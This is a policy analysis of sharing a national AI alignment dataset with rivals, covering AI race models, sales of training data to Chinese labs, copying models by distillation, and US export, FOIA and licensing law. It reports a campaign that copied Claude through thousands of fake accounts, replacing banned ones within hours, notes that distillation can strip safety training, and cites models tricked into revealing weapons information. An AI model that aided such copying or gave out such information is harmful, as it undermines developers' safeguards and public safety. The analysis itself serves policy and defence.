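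This treats all accidents as equally harmful. If the rival also moved its systems into riskier uses and the average accident did 25% more harm as a result, the break-even factor would fall to 1.33.

The sponsor may also lose some economic or military advantage. Let *L* be the cost of that loss, measured in accidents, so that *L* = 2 means that the loss is as bad as two serious accidents. Sharing is then worthwhile only if 10 − 6*g* is greater than *L*, which means that *g* must be below (10 − *L*)/6. With *L* = 2, the break-even factor is 1.33 instead of 1.67:

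| Deployments after sharing | Expected accidents | Net benefit with no lost advantage | Net benefit if *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | +4 | +2 |
| 125 | 7.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 150 | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| 167 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 200 | 12 | −2 | −4 |

If the lost advantage is worth more than four accidents, sharing is a mistake even if the rival doesn't make a single extra deployment.

The result also depends on whose harm the sponsor counts. If only a quarter of the harm from each accident crosses the border, a purely self-interested sponsor would value preventing the four accidents abroad as much as preventing one at home. Losing an advantage worth as much as preventing one domestic accident would cancel that benefit. A sponsor that wants AI to be safer everywhere would count foreign victims in full and be more willing to share.

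No published study appears to have measured how much expert feedback reduces accidents, or how much more developers deploy in response. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to work out when a rival would deploy much more.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

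Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. However, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

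*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could be one way to reduce enmity.

In the same model, more information also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if they know each other's too. "Information" here means knowledge of the teams' capabilities, so this result is not an argument against sharing safety data. It would be relevant if the dataset included detailed results for the sponsor's best unreleased models, which could show a rival how close the race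 was.

A small change to the original model can account for shared safety knowledge. Suppose each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by *k* units, instead of 1. When all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, maximum enmity and *k* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If shared data lowers *k* by 20% for every team, to 0.8, the chance falls to 37.5%. But if the data also helps the second team catch up, and the lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance rises to 62.5%. Sharing reduces the risk only if the lead shrinks by a smaller percentage than *k* does.

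Stafford and colleagues modelled the decision to deploy in more detail in a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk. Both states regard a disaster as worse than losing the race, but they also want to win, and they want it more when enmity is high.

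In the paper's example with fairly low enmity (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states wait. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions at once. The table shows the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model with the paper's settings and on the assumption that the states settle on the least dangerous stable strategies:

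| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall risk with enmity of 0.3 | Overall risk with enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At the lower level of enmity, reducing the risk per deployment from 22% to 16% roughly quadruples the overall risk, because the states stop waiting. Even a reduction to 6% leaves the overall risk higher than it was at 22%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation. At the higher level of enmity, the states were already deploying their most powerful versions at 22%, so any reduction in the risk per deployment makes the race safer. Safety knowledge is therefore more likely to help in a race between bitter enemies than in one between moderate rivals, although less enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

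The model has only three levels of knowledge and a single decisive prize, and it assumes both states benefit equally from safety improvements. It also covers technologies that states use to gain power over each other, which are quite different from medical chatbots.

Based on these models, shared knowledge could increase total risk in two ways. First, if fear of accidents is holding the rival back, the new knowledge may persuade it to deploy more AI without making those extra deployments safe. Second, the data may shrink the leader's advantage so much that the leader takes fewer precautions, even though they have become easier to take.

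Fear of accidents does not seem to deter developers of ordinary AI assistants much. DeepSeek, for instance, lets anyone download R1 without the filter that protects its own service. Better medical corrections would probably make such a model safer without much affecting the decision to release it. But Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that fear of terrible mistakes had kept the major powers from fielding fully autonomous weapons. Expert feedback that made such weapons somewhat more reliable could lead a government to use them too early. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can reduce the risk substantially. A later section considers delayed release.

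### Sharing in return for restraint

The sponsor could also ask for something in exchange for access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, although alliances and other factors also helped keep that number low. Critics worry that the civilian help spread weapons technology.

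In one model of a technology race, a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous research. Paying the laggard instead works less well, because once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

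Under open release, the sponsor could not trade the data for promises from a rival, because the rival would get the data anyway. Under restricted access, the sponsor could provide each year's new records only if the rival had kept its side of the agreement. However, a promise not to use the data for military purposes would be hard to verify.

Incident reports may be a more realistic request. RAND prefers cooperation on such non-technical matters because it reveals less about how to build AI. RAND also notes that all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. If a rival also reported how many systems it had deployed, the sponsor could estimate the accident rate and the growth in deployments, both of which it would need to judge whether sharing had reduced the number of accidents.

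## How far could restrictions keep such data from rival developers?

Restrictions would probably delay a well-funded rival by months, but would rarely stop it from getting something similar. A developer without access could buy comparable data, pay its own specialists to make it, or imitate a model trained on it. It could also steal the data. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the American data company Mercor lost Meta's business because of a breach. Restrictions would work best for material that rivals can't learn from public models, such as held-out test sets.

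### Buying similar data

American companies already sell expert-made training data to Chinese AI laboratories. These companies hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists as contractors to write examples, answers and grading rules. On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with such companies.

That figure is a second-hand estimate. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on market-size estimates from executives at the Chinese technology companies Tencent and ByteDance, according to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter that summarised the Forbes report. The sales that Forbes tied to particular companies are much smaller. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. Its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so if half of that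 came in the second quarter, its Chinese customers were paying about $25 million a year. Its competitor AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from China. Together, the two companies' sales to China are about 15% of the estimate.

Other sellers may account for the rest. In November 2026, ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese laboratories, though its evidence varied by company, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The true total could still be well below $500 million. Even at $500 million, the six laboratories would spend an average of $83 million each with American sellers. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation.

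Much of the interest is in training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and gets feedback. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. A guide that Mercor published in September doesn't mention such a sale, but it suggests that a fairly small expert-made collection can be useful. Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a separate 480-task test rose from 16% to 27%.

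Sellers also reuse what they learn. According to Roko's Basilisk, they work out grading rules and production methods on custom projects for American laboratories, then use the same methods to make standard datasets for several buyers. A Chinese laboratory that buys one can skip months of trial and error. A government planning a national dataset might well hire one of these companies to recruit the experts. Surge AI has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. A contractor could keep every record of the national dataset secret and still use the methods it learned on the project to make datasets for a rival.

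Sales of training data to Chinese developers may grow. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people with knowledge of the plan who say that Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and wants more Chinese model developers as clients. But US Representative Michael McCaul has warned the sellers to stop working for China if they want government contracts. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily Online, 2026) criticised his demand.

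In December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales, Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese clients but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The earlier 2% figure may cover a different period. Both critics have a commercial interest in the dispute, though Scale AI walked away from a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds.

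An American ban would cover most of the big sellers, but not all of them. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), which proposes extending US data-security rules to these sales, cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly works for Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

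### Making it at home

Several observers describe China's own data industry as weak. Dagher cites a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, who complained that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Dagher also cites the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to that of the United States.

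*大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item. The supplier labelled about 5% of the data carefully and padded out the rest. The article puts Chinese spending on high-end data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. That is hard to reconcile with $500 million a year going to American sellers alone, unless the two figures cover different kinds of data.

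The weakness may not last. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) estimates that Chinese data companies are six months to a year behind their American counterparts. One of them, UniPat, was less than a year old in September 2026, when it was reportedly raising money at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba as the expected lead investor. Chinese laboratories have also become stricter customers. They train models with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

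China has millions of doctors and engineers, and its technology companies have started hiring such specialists for this work. Alibaba's Siriser platform and ByteDance's Xpert pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The tasks include drafting legal advice and assessing a company's profitability, and can take hours. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to play a larger part in data annotation. This fits a policy that began in 2020, when Beijing designated data a factor of production, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026) describes.

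At those rates, experts' pay would hardly deter a large company. Anthropic's 2022 collection had about 160,000 comparisons. Paying Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan per comparison for the same number would cost 16 to 80 million yuan, or roughly $2 million to $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because judging two short answers should take much less time than the tasks on these platforms.

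Organising the experts is harder than paying them. Dagher quotes the research group Epoch AI, which interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard". The padded order is an example of what happens when nobody checks. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have plenty of pharmacologists and still produce a poor dataset, at least until it learned to write good guidelines and detect careless work.

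A rival might also try to replace the experts with AI. In Alibaba's comparison of labels for mathematics, human labels were much better for finding errors but not for picking the best answer. Judging research seems to be harder for machines. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, so this is weak evidence that the model had any skill. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November and found that newer models scored near or below chance.

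TASTE covers a kind of judgement that is unusually difficult and on which people often disagree. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, whereas a model can look up whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. AI feedback will probably replace experts first on questions that reference works can answer. A rival would still have to pay people to judge questions such as how much caution a medical answer can include before it stops being useful.

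### Imitating a model trained on it

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's outputs. Developers often use it legitimately to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. Someone who wants to copy a competitor's model can do the following:

1. Send the competitor's model a large number of questions.
2. Record its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Train another model to give similar answers to the same questions.

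Suppose an American laboratory has trained its model on the pharmacologist's correction about ibuprofen. A foreign developer asks that model about ibuprofen and fifty blood pressure tablets, then trains its own model on the replies. The new model learns to warn about kidney damage, although the developer has never seen record P-0417. The developer could also create new preference data by showing the American model pairs of answers and asking which is better.

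DeepSeek appears to have effectively used Anthropic's model Claude as a reward model, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. A laboratory needs preference data mainly to train a reward model, so one that can use a competitor's model for that purpose has less need for the dataset behind it.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had used at least 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. That is 100 times the number of comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 collection, though MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and focused on coding and the use of software tools. Whenever Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

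Better defences at one company may send copiers to another. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If ten laboratories trained on a national dataset and offered their models to the public, a rival could copy from whichever had the weakest defences. If one of them published its model for anyone to download, the rival wouldn't need fraudulent accounts to copy it. Allies-only access would add more laboratories, and so more models to copy.

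Distillation has limits. A developer can't start copying a model until it has access, so it always starts late, and its own model tends to pick up the original's mistakes. The copied answers also don't show where the experts disagreed. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a laboratory gains from copying. Some companies, including ByteDance, avoid distillation, and Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that this is one reason ByteDance now buys so much data from outside suppliers.

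### What a restriction would still achieve

AI companies pay a lot to keep training data from their competitors. Dagher reports that exclusive training environments sell for four to five times the price of shared ones. He puts the cost of a realistic copy of a workplace chat program at about $300,000. If that were the shared price, an exclusive version would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million, of which about $1 million would pay for exclusivity.

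The extra price that sophisticated buyers pay for exclusive data is good evidence that they expect exclusion to work, at least for a while. But it doesn't measure the value of excluding China, because part of it compensates the seller for lost sales and the buyer shuts out every competitor, including those at home. A national dataset would be available to all the sponsor's own laboratories, so each would gain less from a restriction than from an exclusive purchase.

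Restrictions also force rivals to spend resources replacing the data. Making training data now requires a lot of computing power, because companies use AI models to generate examples and judge answers. Mercor spends more on running models than on its employees. Chinese laboratories have limited access to advanced chips, and every chip they use to replace American data is unavailable for other work. Dagher argues that raising China's costs is worthwhile even if some data still gets through, just as chip smuggling is no reason to export the best chips freely.

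How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. Suppose a record is equally useful for *U* months and then worthless, and that a rival needs *T* months to obtain a substitute that is a fraction *q* as good. A restriction then deprives the rival of this share of the benefit:

1 − *q*(1 − *T*/*U*), for *T* no greater than *U*.

The table gives results for a substitute that is 80% as good (*q* = 0.8). The numbers are only illustrative.

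| Time to obtain a substitute | Benefit lost if the data is useful for 12 months | Benefit lost if it is useful for 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 27% |
| 6 months | 60% | 33% |
| 12 months | 100% | 47% |

A six-month delay thus matters much more for corrections to a particular model's mistakes than for medical knowledge that changes slowly. It could also matter in a close race, since Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. But delays also hurt friendly users. A university that waits six months for approval loses half the useful life of a record that lasts a year.

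These estimates also affect the accident example in the previous section, where *L* was the harm to the sponsor from losing some of its lead. If a rival could soon replace most of the data, the sponsor would give up less of its lead by sharing it, and *L* would be smaller. The safety benefit of sharing would shrink too if the replacement made the rival's models just as safe. It would shrink less if the rival replaced only the parts that made its models more useful.

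### How much of this applies to alignment data?

Almost all the evidence above concerns data that makes models more capable. The data Tencent sought from American sellers, for example, covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. None of the reported sales involved examples of when a model should refuse a request.

Specialists' corrections are the closest match, because their commercial value gives a rival a reason to buy, make or copy something similar. Restricting them would probably give the sponsor a lead of some months, and a longer one in fields where experts rely on judgement that AI can't yet supply.

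A restriction could keep examples of refusal from rivals for much longer, because a rival that doesn't value them has little reason to look for a substitute. The sponsor would gain almost nothing from this, since the examples add little capability and a rival's models are less safe without them. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training while preserving much of a model's ability. One likely reason is that the developer copying a model chooses what to ask it. A developer that wants coding skills asks about code, so its own model sees few examples of refusal. A restriction on the whole dataset might therefore leave a rival's model with much of the expert knowledge but little training in when to refuse.

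Written reasons that contain dangerous information are a better candidate for restriction. For example, a chemist might write a note on a failed route to a nerve agent, which a laboratory would use to train its model to refuse or to train a filter that catches harmful answers. If the training worked, the public model would not repeat the note, and nobody could obtain it by distilling the model. A government could still ask its own chemists, so the restriction would mainly keep the information from criminals and terrorists. ChinaTalk raised similar concerns about training environments for biology and cybersecurity, but did not establish that American companies had sold any to Chinese laboratories.

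Held-out test items are also hard to get by imitation, because no model has trained on them. A rival could write its own test, but it couldn't prepare its models for the sponsor's. The sponsor could lose this protection if it sends the questions to a model on a foreign company's servers, because that company can save them.

The rating guidelines are harder to classify. The previous section treated them as relatively safe to share because professionals already know most of what they contain. The commercial evidence suggests more risk, since grading rules help save a buyer months of work and Chinese data companies seem weakest at quality control. In particular, instructions for selecting raters and catching careless ones could help a rival build a whole dataset of its own.

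## What can law and licences require of people who use the data?

US law would push a federal agency towards publishing a national alignment dataset, and would give the agency little control over users afterwards. To keep the data for allies or vetted users, the agency would need a legal ground for refusing everyone else, and then a signed contract with each recipient. A copyright licence would be a poor substitute, because much of the data may not be protected by copyright and some US judges have let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission.

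### Must a US agency publish the data?

The OPEN Government Data Act, in force since 2019, makes federal data "open by default". Agencies apply it through the Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), which covers any collection of structured or semi-structured records with a common purpose. That includes files in JSON, a format developers often use for preference data. If an agency is allowed to release such a collection, the agency must normally keep it machine-readable, openly licensed and free of restrictions such as registration, fees and limits on use. Even the access request on the French datasets' Hugging Face page would count as a restriction.

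The duty applies only to data that the agency could lawfully release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026), agencies decide what they can release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Foreigners can also make requests, and FOIA does not treat those from allied countries differently. If no exemption covers a record, a company in Hangzhou has the same right to it as a university in Ohio.

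An agency that wanted allies-only or restricted access would therefore have to find an exemption that fits. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, according to a guide from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency. *Overview of Exemptions*, from the federal alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB), lists two others, which protect personal privacy and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". The commercial exemption became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled that information can be confidential even if nobody shows that its release would cause competitive harm, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*.

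The exemptions would probably apply to the dataset as follows:

| Part of the dataset | Most likely exemption | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training records | None | Poorly, unless Congress passes a special law |
| Written reasons containing weapons information | National security | Well, if an official has classified them |
| Contributor details | Personal privacy | Well |
| Rating guidelines supplied by a contractor | Confidential commercial information | Well, if the contractor keeps them private |
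| Held-out test set written by agency staff | Unclear | Doubtful, since nobody outside government supplied it |

The test set is the most worrying row, because rivals can't easily get those questions any other way. Congress could solve the problem by passing a law, since another exemption covers data that a separate statute protects. The Department of Justice keeps a table of such statutes, including one that protects pesticide data that would identify individual producers. A similar law for the dataset could name the parts to withhold and the users who may see them, which would be safer than stretching an exemption that Congress wrote for something else.

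Even a restricted dataset's existence would be hard to keep secret. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to list each data asset in an inventory within 90 days of creating the asset. Agencies must publish the inventory, but they can redact sensitive entries. Data on national security systems, such as military or intelligence networks, is exempt.

The sponsor's duties also depend on who holds the data. Government-owned laboratories run by contractors fall outside the Act, and so do universities working on federal grants. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a grantee's data doesn't become a federal record just because the government paid for it. A sponsor could therefore avoid most of these duties by having a university hold the dataset. Buying the dataset from a company would not have the same effect, because a database in an agency's possession can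 fall under the Act even if a company owns the contents.

### Who would own the data?

Work that federal employees produce as part of their job has no copyright in the United States. If the pharmacologist behind P-0417 worked at a veterans' hospital and wrote the ibuprofen correction as part of the job, anyone in the country could copy it, and the government could not attach a copyright licence to it. The government might still claim copyright under other countries' laws.

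Most of the experts would probably work for contractors or universities, which are under different rules. Under the standard clause in federal contracts, the government may use and publish data first produced under the contract however it likes, and the contractor needs permission to claim copyright in most of it. A stricter clause, meant partly for data whose distribution the government needs to limit, bars the contractor from releasing the data and lets the agency require the contractor to transfer any copyright. A university with a grant can usually keep the copyright, but the agency can use and publish the work for federal purposes without paying.

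A sponsor that wants to set licence conditions would do best to have people outside government write the records, and to agree who will own them before the writing starts. Otherwise, it may end up with a collection in which anyone can copy the records by government doctors but not those by private doctors.

### Export controls start when publication stops

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US controls on exports of civilian goods and knowledge that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out what they cover. The important category for information is "technology", which roughly means the knowledge needed to develop, make or use a product. The regulations don't cover advice about ibuprofen, which isn't technology in this sense, but they might cover an engineer's correction to an answer about making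 advanced chips. Even then, the sender would need a licence only for certain combinations of technology, destination and user.

The regulations don't cover published information. Information counts as published once anyone can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a public website. Sending a dataset to foreign reviewers also counts if the aim is to publish it. An open release would therefore be lawful under these rules even though people in China could download it, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and files for making guns.

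The export regulations also exclude fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are normally shared and whose researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. If the researchers later decide to withhold the results, the regulations apply to any technology in them. The chip engineer's correction would therefore be free of export controls on a public website, but might need a licence if the sponsor shared it only with allies.

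If the data is restricted, the "deemed export" rule also applies. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese doctoral student in Boston reads the chip correction on a colleague's screen, the university has exported it to China. The person's country is determined by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and became British counts as British. A related rule covers laboratories abroad, so a partner in London might have to check its own staff.

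South Korea's release left it unclear whether access depended on nationality or location. Under US export law, both matter. An exception in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* lets American universities release some technology to full-time regular employees, but it would not help the student.

A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers weapons information such as the chemist's note on a nerve agent and has a narrower exclusion for public information. These rules could also affect laboratories that train on such notes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests of public models from four American developers. When asked straightforward questions, every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one weapons category. The article argues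 that the company running the model is probably the legal exporter, even when a user tricks the model into answering. A company that accepted this argument might prefer a dataset without the chemist's notes.

### The rule on Americans' personal data

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, set out in the final rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), restricts deals that would give countries of concern, or people and companies linked to them, access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. The program would cover little of an alignment dataset. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025) limits the term to six kinds of information, including health, financial and genetic data, and excludes anything that doesn't relate to an individual, such as the pharmacologist's correction about two drugs. It also excludes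 data that the public can already get lawfully, for instance from an open repository.

Contributor details are a closer case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) includes pseudonymised and even encrypted data, so replacing names with codes such as P-0417 doesn't avoid the rule. However, the rule applies only to data on more than 100,000 Americans for ordinary identifiers, or more than 10,000 for health data. A list of 5,000 experts would normally be too small, but a collection of real patients' questions might be large enough if the records could be linked to the people who asked them. The regulations' *Exempt Transactions* also exempts official government business, which would probably cover the sponsor's own releases.

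Congress has also limited how far a president could extend the program. The program rests on a law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency. The law doesn't let them regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, photographs and CD-ROMs. The Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* describes how people challenging restrictions on the app relied on this exception, often called the Berman Amendment, in court. In 2020 federal judges blocked those restrictions, partly because they found that the exception probably protected users' videos.

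The Justice Department reads the exception more narrowly. *Information or informational materials*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits the exception to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. The exception also doesn't cover anything unfinished when the parties make the deal, such as a dataset that a seller will build to a buyer's specifications.

An alignment dataset contains both expressive and functional material. The pharmacologist's written reason expresses a professional opinion, so it has a good claim to protection. A column showing that B beat A two hundred thousand times looks much more functional. No court appears to have ruled on such a dataset, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Berman Amendment only limits the president's power to use emergency law to stop people from sending information abroad,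 so it would not force the sponsor to share data it had kept.

### A proposal to restrict sales

Dagher's September 2026 proposal would use the same emergency law to stop American companies from selling expert-made training data to Chinese AI developers. The president would declare the supply of "AI development services" to countries of concern a national emergency, and the Justice Department would add a rule to the Data Security Program. The department would keep a list of developers that companies could not sell to. Sellers would have to find out who owned any other customer and what that customer planned to train, and would be liable for ignoring obvious warning signs.

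Dagher expects this to be easier to enforce than limits on who may use a chatbot, because data companies have only a few large customers. Existing law also gives people who report violations 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and the industry's tens of thousands of contractors would be well placed to notice violations.

The proposal exempts datasets that are available to the general public. One reason is the First Amendment, which makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing information. Another is the Berman Amendment, which the rule would avoid conflicting with by regulating a service performed to a customer's order rather than information that already exists. Banning the sale of a dataset to a Chinese laboratory would also achieve little if the laboratory could download it for free.

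If the government adopted the proposal, a company that had helped build the national dataset could not make a custom version for a listed Chinese developer. A rule limited to custom work would not cover the standard datasets that sellers make for several buyers, because those are already complete when sold. The Justice Department could try to include them as functional data, but then the rule would depend on the department's untested reading of the Berman Amendment.

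### Chinese and European rules

China has proposed a similar exemption for public material. On 16 October 2026 its government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not technology already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

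Simplified licensing still requires a licence, whereas US export rules do not cover most information once it is published. China may also tighten its rules on data. Dagher cites reports that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad. If China imposes such restrictions, an American sponsor that published its records could not count on getting similar ones in return.

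In the European Union, a 1996 directive lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it, even if the contents have no copyright. The United States has no equivalent right. Unlike a contract, the EU right applies to people who never agreed to any terms. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial update can start a new term.

The EU's database right protects only makers based in the EU, so an American agency could not claim it. It also has no force in China. To qualify, the maker must have invested heavily in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The EU's top court ruled in 2004 that money spent creating the contents doesn't count, so a French sponsor that paid doctors to write new judgements might not qualify. It would have a stronger claim if it also spent a lot on verifying and organising the judgements.

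EU law lets people with lawful access copy material for text and data mining, which probably includes much AI training, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners can't use a reservation to exclude research organisations doing scientific research. A European sponsor that published its data could therefore object to commercial training but not to most university work.

### Licences, from loosest to strictest

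Most open datasets use a public licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that writes standard licences. The table compares the main options with a signed agreement:

| Terms | What users must do | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain dedication (CC0) | Nothing | Nobody |
| Attribution (CC BY) | Credit the source when sharing the material | Anyone who shares protected material |
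| Non-commercial (CC BY-NC) | Also avoid commercial use | Anyone whose use needs copyright permission |
| Share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms | Anyone who shares an adapted version |
| Use restrictions | Avoid listed uses, such as weapons development | Anyone who needs permission or has accepted the terms |
| Signed data use agreement | Whatever the two sides agree | The organisation that signed |

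Only the first row clearly fits data that a US agency must publish. The law defines an open licence as one with no restrictions on copying, distributing or adapting the data. CC0 qualifies under the federal guidance page *Open Licenses*, although it is technically a waiver of rights rather than a licence.

An attribution licence requires little of a developer. A company that trains on the records privately and never republishes them probably doesn't have to give credit, because it hasn't shared anything.

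Non-commercial terms can exclude the wrong people. Creative Commons defines a use as non-commercial if it is not mainly intended for commercial advantage or payment. That would exclude a start-up building a safer medical chatbot but might allow a foreign army's research laboratory. A sponsor worried about military rivals would gain little from such a licence.

Share-alike terms would help if the sponsor wanted corrections back, because anyone who fixed errors in the records and published the result would have to let others use the fixed version too. The law is unsettled on whether a model trained on the records counts as an adapted version, so a sponsor should not rely on share-alike terms to make companies release their models.

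Restrictions on use can address the sponsor's concerns directly, for instance by banning weapons work or attempts to reverse the labels. But the sponsor would seldom find out about a breach, since a developer can train a model in private and not disclose that it used the data.

A data use agreement can go further, with rules on storage, inspections, deletion and where the data goes next. For example, *US DPA Attachment 2*, from the advertising technology company Adagio, forbids foreign recipients of Americans' sensitive data from selling or licensing it to countries of concern. The Data Security Program requires sellers to include such terms in many deals with other foreign buyers. A national sponsor could use similar terms for records that the program doesn't cover.

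### Two licences in one dataset

The dataset page for PRISM, the collection of rated conversations described earlier, puts the text written by participants under CC BY and the AI models' answers under CC BY-NC. Anyone who uses the answers must also follow the terms of the company that provided the model. The page also forbids attempts to identify participants.

To collect the data, Kirk and colleagues used 12 models through companies' paid services and 9 that were openly available. The models' terms matter because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the 12, restrict customers from using answers to develop competing AI models, and another laboratory would want an alignment dataset for that purpose.

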